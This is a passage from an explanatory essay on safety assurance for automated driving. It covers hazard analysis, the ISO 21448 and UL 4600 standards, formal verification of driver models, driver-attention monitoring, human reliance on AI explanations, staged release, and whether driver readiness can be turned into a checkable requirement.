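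The diagram can also misrepresent the driver. In *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, Monkhouse and Ward (2024) point out that some systems steer at the same time as the driver. A diagram that places the driver above the software as its supervisor does not fit such a car, so analysts have to model the driver differently.

STPA can also make road tests more useful. *A system safety assurance framework* argues that the number of miles driven matters less than the situations encountered. It extends STPA with a model of what the person in the car understands, and uses the hazards identified this way to choose test scenarios. The team applied this method to a prototype Level 4 car and its safety driver. Uber's operator in Tempe was also a safety driver, on a fixed route that gave her little to do.

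### Standards for misuse and safety cases

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that road vehicles cause even when nothing in them has broken, such as when a camera cannot recognise an overturned lorry. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the car to deal with known hazards, and search for unknown ones through analysis, varied tests and data from cars in use.

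The standard also requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. It distinguishes misuse that can directly trigger dangerous behaviour from misuse that makes such behaviour harder to control. A driver who switches on motorway lane-keeping in a town may cause the system to steer wrongly. A driver who reads a message on a motorway doesn't make the system steer any worse, but isn't ready to correct it. The maker could address the first kind of misuse by limiting where the system works, and the second by monitoring the driver's attention.

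ISO 21448 makes it harder for a maker to assume that everyone follows the manual. But the maker still decides which misuse is foreseeable and how much risk is acceptable, and it has a financial interest in both decisions. The standard gives no general figure for how often drivers look away, so a team that underestimates this can follow every step and still release a dangerous car.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is broader and applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who called the San Francisco blackout an operational management failure, led its drafting. The standard requires a safety case, in which the company makes claims, supports them with evidence, and chooses indicators that would show if a claim stopped being true. The safety case has to address a list of topics, including maintenance, the people around the vehicle and the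 company's safety culture, but the standard does not set a minimum level of performance.

The invented company with 800 cars and 20 remote staff could include the following claim.

| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | A car that needs remote help never blocks a traffic lane for more than two minutes |
| **Argument** | Staff answer within one minute, and the car then needs less than a minute to clear the lane |
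| **Evidence** | Records of answer times, and a drill in which half the fleet asks for help at once |
| **Operating assumption** | Cars never send more than 40 requests a minute |
| **Indicator** | Requests per minute, and the longest current wait |
| **Action** | At 30 requests a minute, the company starts to withdraw cars |

The drill would reveal the weakness, which does not appear in records from ordinary days. Even without a drill, writing down the assumption would prompt an assessor to ask what happens in a power cut.

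Safety cases have failed badly when their writers assumed from the start that the system was safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the loss. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because of its 30-year record. UL 4600 is meant to prevent this by requiring independent assessment and calling for companies to look for evidence against their claims. It is too new for anyone to compare accident rates with and without it.

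### Models of people that a computer can check

According to Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), safety analysts have traditionally treated the operator mainly as someone who will prevent a hazard from becoming an accident. Formal models instead represent what operators may do, including their mistakes, and a computer checks these models together with the machine.

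*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews research on verifying how people and automation interact. In one method, engineers write a task model, which divides a person's job into activities and then into single actions, with conditions for when each may occur. They combine it with models of the machine and its surroundings. A program called a model checker then searches every state the combined model can reach for any that break a given requirement. If it finds one, it lists the steps that led there, which are called a counterexample.

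Bolton and colleagues modelled a driver with simple cruise control on a road where another car merges from the side and a traffic light stands at the end. The requirement was that the car must never be moving at the junction when the light is red:

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\neg(\text{car at junction} \wedge \text{light red} \wedge \text{car not stopped})$$

**AG** means "in every state of every possible run", and the rest describes what must not happen. The model checker found a violation in which the driver sets the cruise control, then accelerates to get ahead of the merging car and stays at the higher speed. When the light turns red, the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, but the car slows only to the speed set earlier and carries on through the junction. The driver and the cruise control both behave normally at each step, and the danger comes from the sequence, which a test driver might never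 try.

Formal models can include people's mistakes too. Bolton's group developed a method that automatically adds errors, such as skipped or repeated actions, up to a maximum the analyst sets. With this and a related method for lapses of attention, they found problems in models of a radiation therapy machine and a pump that patients use to control their own pain relief. Other researchers modelled a cash machine and showed that a customer could take the money and leave the card behind. They then proved that returning the card first prevented this.

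One study in the review comes close to Bainbridge's argument about fading knowledge. Denis Javaux started with a model of everything a pilot needs to know about an autopilot, then let the parts pilots seldom use decay. The remaining knowledge was enough for ordinary flights but led to mode confusion in rare conditions.

The main technical limit is the size of the model. If a model of a car has a million states, adding ten yes-or-no facts about the driver can multiply that number by 1,024, to about a billion. Task models with added human errors also don't represent why those errors happen, so they can show that skipping a step is dangerous but can't predict when a driver is likely to skip it. Cognitive models, which represent how a person chooses an action, can supply a reason but are harder to build. Bolton and colleagues found little or no work that derived workload or trust from formal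 verification. Part of the difficulty, according to Wang and Pinto, is that researchers understand workload, trust, vigilance and boredom in general terms but struggle to define them precisely or measure them directly.

Other models calculate how likely an outcome is. Here is a small invented example. A driver looks at the road for 20 seconds on average and then away for two seconds on average, and a glance away is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. A hazard that appears at a random time will cause a crash if the driver does not look back within three seconds. The probability is

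$$P = \frac{2}{20+2}\times e^{-3/2} \approx 0.02$$

The fraction is the share of time the driver spends looking away, and the exponential is the chance that the glance lasts another three seconds. If months of smooth driving lengthen the average glance to six seconds, the probability rises to 14%. The calculation is exact in both cases, but the answer changes sevenfold with the average glance length, which the maker can only learn by watching drivers.

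Recent research tries to obtain such numbers from data or psychological theory. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a study that extracted patterns of behaviour from the records of patients with insulin pumps, then calculated how each pattern affected their blood sugar. It also describes a driver-assistance system that researchers designed to meet its requirements when used by a driver modelled in ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) derives a simpler model from a cognitive one and uses it to calculate when a system should take on more or less of the task. The researchers then simulate the result and use any failure to correct the simpler model, so that it better matches the cognitive one. Only experiments with people can show whether either model matches a tired driver.

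Formal models are most useful for finding dangerous sequences of events, which experimenters can then try with real people. Bolton and colleagues recommend this combination because people in a laboratory seldom encounter a rare sequence on their own.

### Cameras, alerts, prompts and explanations

Makers can also try to ensure that users behave as assumed. For example, a driver-assistance system can check the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel or tracking the driver's eyes with a camera. If the driver seems inattentive, the system shows a warning light, then adds sounds or vibration, and may finally slow the car.

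Alerts that prompt drivers to pay attention change behaviour quickly. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who had driven a Tesla for more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car monitored them by measuring force on the steering wheel. The drivers set off nearly 3,900 warnings, typically responded within about three seconds, and seldom let the alerts escalate. But they usually just nudged the wheel, which a person can do without looking up. The study shows that drivers learn what stops the warnings, so it matters whether stopping them requires watching the road.

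A camera that tracks the driver's gaze tests something closer to that. From July 2026, EU rules require all new cars to warn drivers who look down for too long, which means 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. In the example with six-second glances, a warning that always brought the driver's eyes back to the road after 3.5 seconds would reduce the crash probability from 14% to about 1.3%. Real drivers will sometimes ignore the warning or look up only briefly, so the benefit would be smaller.

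Many driver-assistance systems have had weak safeguards. In March 2024, the Institute rated the safeguards of 14 systems and judged 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. A camera that checks where the driver is looking does not guarantee attention either, because a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and no camera yet measures that directly. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) mention fatal collisions involving Ford's BlueCruise, which uses such a camera.

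For decisions that allow more time, designers can ask people to think before they see the machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who replaced ingredients in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, these designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

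Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction may reject the safer one. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought, and they take time to use. A radiologist can form an opinion before seeing the software's marks, but a driver cannot plan an emergency stop before the car reports an obstacle.

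Explanations often fail, although they seem like an easier remedy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that earlier experiments had often used an AI system that was more accurate than the participants. In those experiments, anything that persuades people to agree with the system will improve their results. Suppose an explanation makes people accept ten percentage points more of the system's answers, right or wrong, in a task with two possible answers. If the system is right 90% of the time, people gain nine correct answers per hundred and lose one. If it is right half the time, they gain five and lose five.

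Bansal and colleagues chose a system about as accurate as their participants. The participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions. When they saw the system's answer and its confidence, they did better than either people or the system alone. Adding an explanation did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

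Newer experiments suggest that the content of an explanation matters. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), tested 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave its sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. In another 2025 experiment, with 628 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations addressing the choice a person would probably have made improved people's own decision-making skills, compared with ordinary explanations, without making their decisions less accurate. As in the skin-lesion experiment of Ventura and colleagues, where a warning about a specific weakness helped, people received something they could use to test the answer.

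### Releasing in stages and watching the assumptions

No analysis before release will find every assumption. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three specialist workshops, that assurance depends on its context and is "not once and for all". They want developers to state what a result does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in the surroundings.

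One response is to release a system to a few users and expand only if it performs well. The arithmetic shows why the expansion should be gradual. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a crash, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. If the next stage covers *k* times as many miles, the number of crashes to expect could still be as high as

$$kn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3k$$

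A company that expands tenfold after a first stage without crashes may therefore face up to 30 crashes in the next stage, while one that doubles its mileage may face up to six. Expanding in larger steps produces evidence sooner but exposes more people to the risk in the meantime.

Staged release cannot reveal problems that appear only in a large fleet, such as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests. A company can look for such problems only by simulating the larger fleet or running a drill.

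After release, companies can count failed assumptions as well as accidents. In the earlier invented example, an assumption failed in one hour in a thousand, and an accident happened once in about 99,000 hours. A fleet operating 10,000 hours a week would record ten failed assumptions a week and about one accident every ten weeks. If the assumption began to fail twice as often, the company would probably notice within a few weeks, but it might need a year or more if it counted only accidents.

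In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1976 about errors and near misses, including those that hurt nobody. American road regulators rely more on crash reports. NHTSA has required reports of crashes involving driver assistance and driverless systems since 2021, but in June 2025 it stopped requiring them for driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was that a vehicle needed towing. The change reduces paperwork, but it also removes reports of some minor crashes that might have warned of a serious one.

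Machines can monitor some assumptions. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a car's brakes slow it less than they should. The monitor cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid some roads or stop altogether, so engineers also have to design and verify the response. A more ambitious proposal is a dynamic assurance case, in which the system records its own requirements and evidence and can identify which verification results no longer apply. It could then warn its users or run new tests. Leahy and colleagues acknowledge that the component performing these checks would also need to be verified.

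### Can "the driver is ready to take over" become a checkable requirement?

Leahy and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need methods for turning legal, ethical and social requirements into functional ones, which engineers can test or prove. Their reason is that when a person makes the decisions, society can leave "reasonable" undefined and judge each case afterwards, but a machine needs an instruction beforehand. They present such methods as a research goal and accept that current specification languages may be unable to express some properties. Abeywickrama and colleagues are more cautious and leave formalisation until people better understand what trustworthiness requires.

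Selbst, boyd and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They wrote about attempts to define fairness for machine learning, but their argument applies more widely. Engineers describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out the people and institutions around it. Selbst and colleagues argued that these people and institutions often determine whether a social requirement has been met, and they named five traps that engineers can fall into by leaving them out.

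Readiness to take over is a good test case because both sides can make an argument about it. An engineer might define a driver as ready if their eyes have been on the road for most of the last few seconds, a hand is on the wheel, and they answered the last alert within three seconds. A computer can check all three conditions. The table applies each trap to this definition.

| Trap | What it means | What the definition of readiness misses |
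|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | Engineers model only part of the system that matters | Advertising may have persuaded the driver that the car needs no help |
| **Portability** | A solution from one setting may not suit another | Alert volunteers in a simulator may react faster than a tired driver at night |
| **Formalism** | A formula cannot capture everything a social concept means | The driver may be watching but not know which functions are on |
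| **Ripple effect** | The technology changes how people behave | Drivers learn to satisfy the sensor with a nudge of the wheel |
| **Solutionism** | The best answer may not be a technical one | A company could train drivers or leave the feature out |

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a design, then still in progress, in which sensors record the driver's eye movements and heart rate, and a neural network estimates attentiveness from them. A formally verified controller then decides whether to alert the driver or change the car's speed. The proof can guarantee the right response to each estimate, but not that the estimate is accurate. If the network mistakes a daydreaming driver for an attentive one, the controller will not intervene.

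The objection is convincing against a maker that treats a passed check as proof of readiness, but much weaker against using the check to detect drivers who are not ready. A driver who has looked at a phone for ten seconds is not ready on any sensible definition, whatever the advertising said. A car that reliably detected long glances could have slowed down or warned some of the drivers in NHTSA's crash files. Engineers can therefore verify part of the requirement if they describe the check as a test for unreadiness.

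Several of the traps also suggest work for engineers, who can test tired drivers, ask them which functions are on, and measure whether they learn to cheat the sensor. Selbst and colleagues accepted abstraction but recommended drawing its boundaries to include people and institutions, much as STPA does when it puts the maker in the diagram. *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) similarly proposes basing formal methods on how users actually understand trust, though it offers a research agenda and no results.

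No proof can settle how much time a car must give its driver to take over. An experiment might show that 95% of drivers can do so within eight seconds and 99% within 15, but someone must still decide whether to leave one driver in 20 or one in 100 without enough time. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act leaves that kind of choice to the authorities that approve vehicles, and engineers can then check a design against the chosen number. A maker that cannot meet it could instead build a car that slows down and pulls over safely without the driver's help. That would be harder to build, but the maker would no longer have to prove that the driver was ready.
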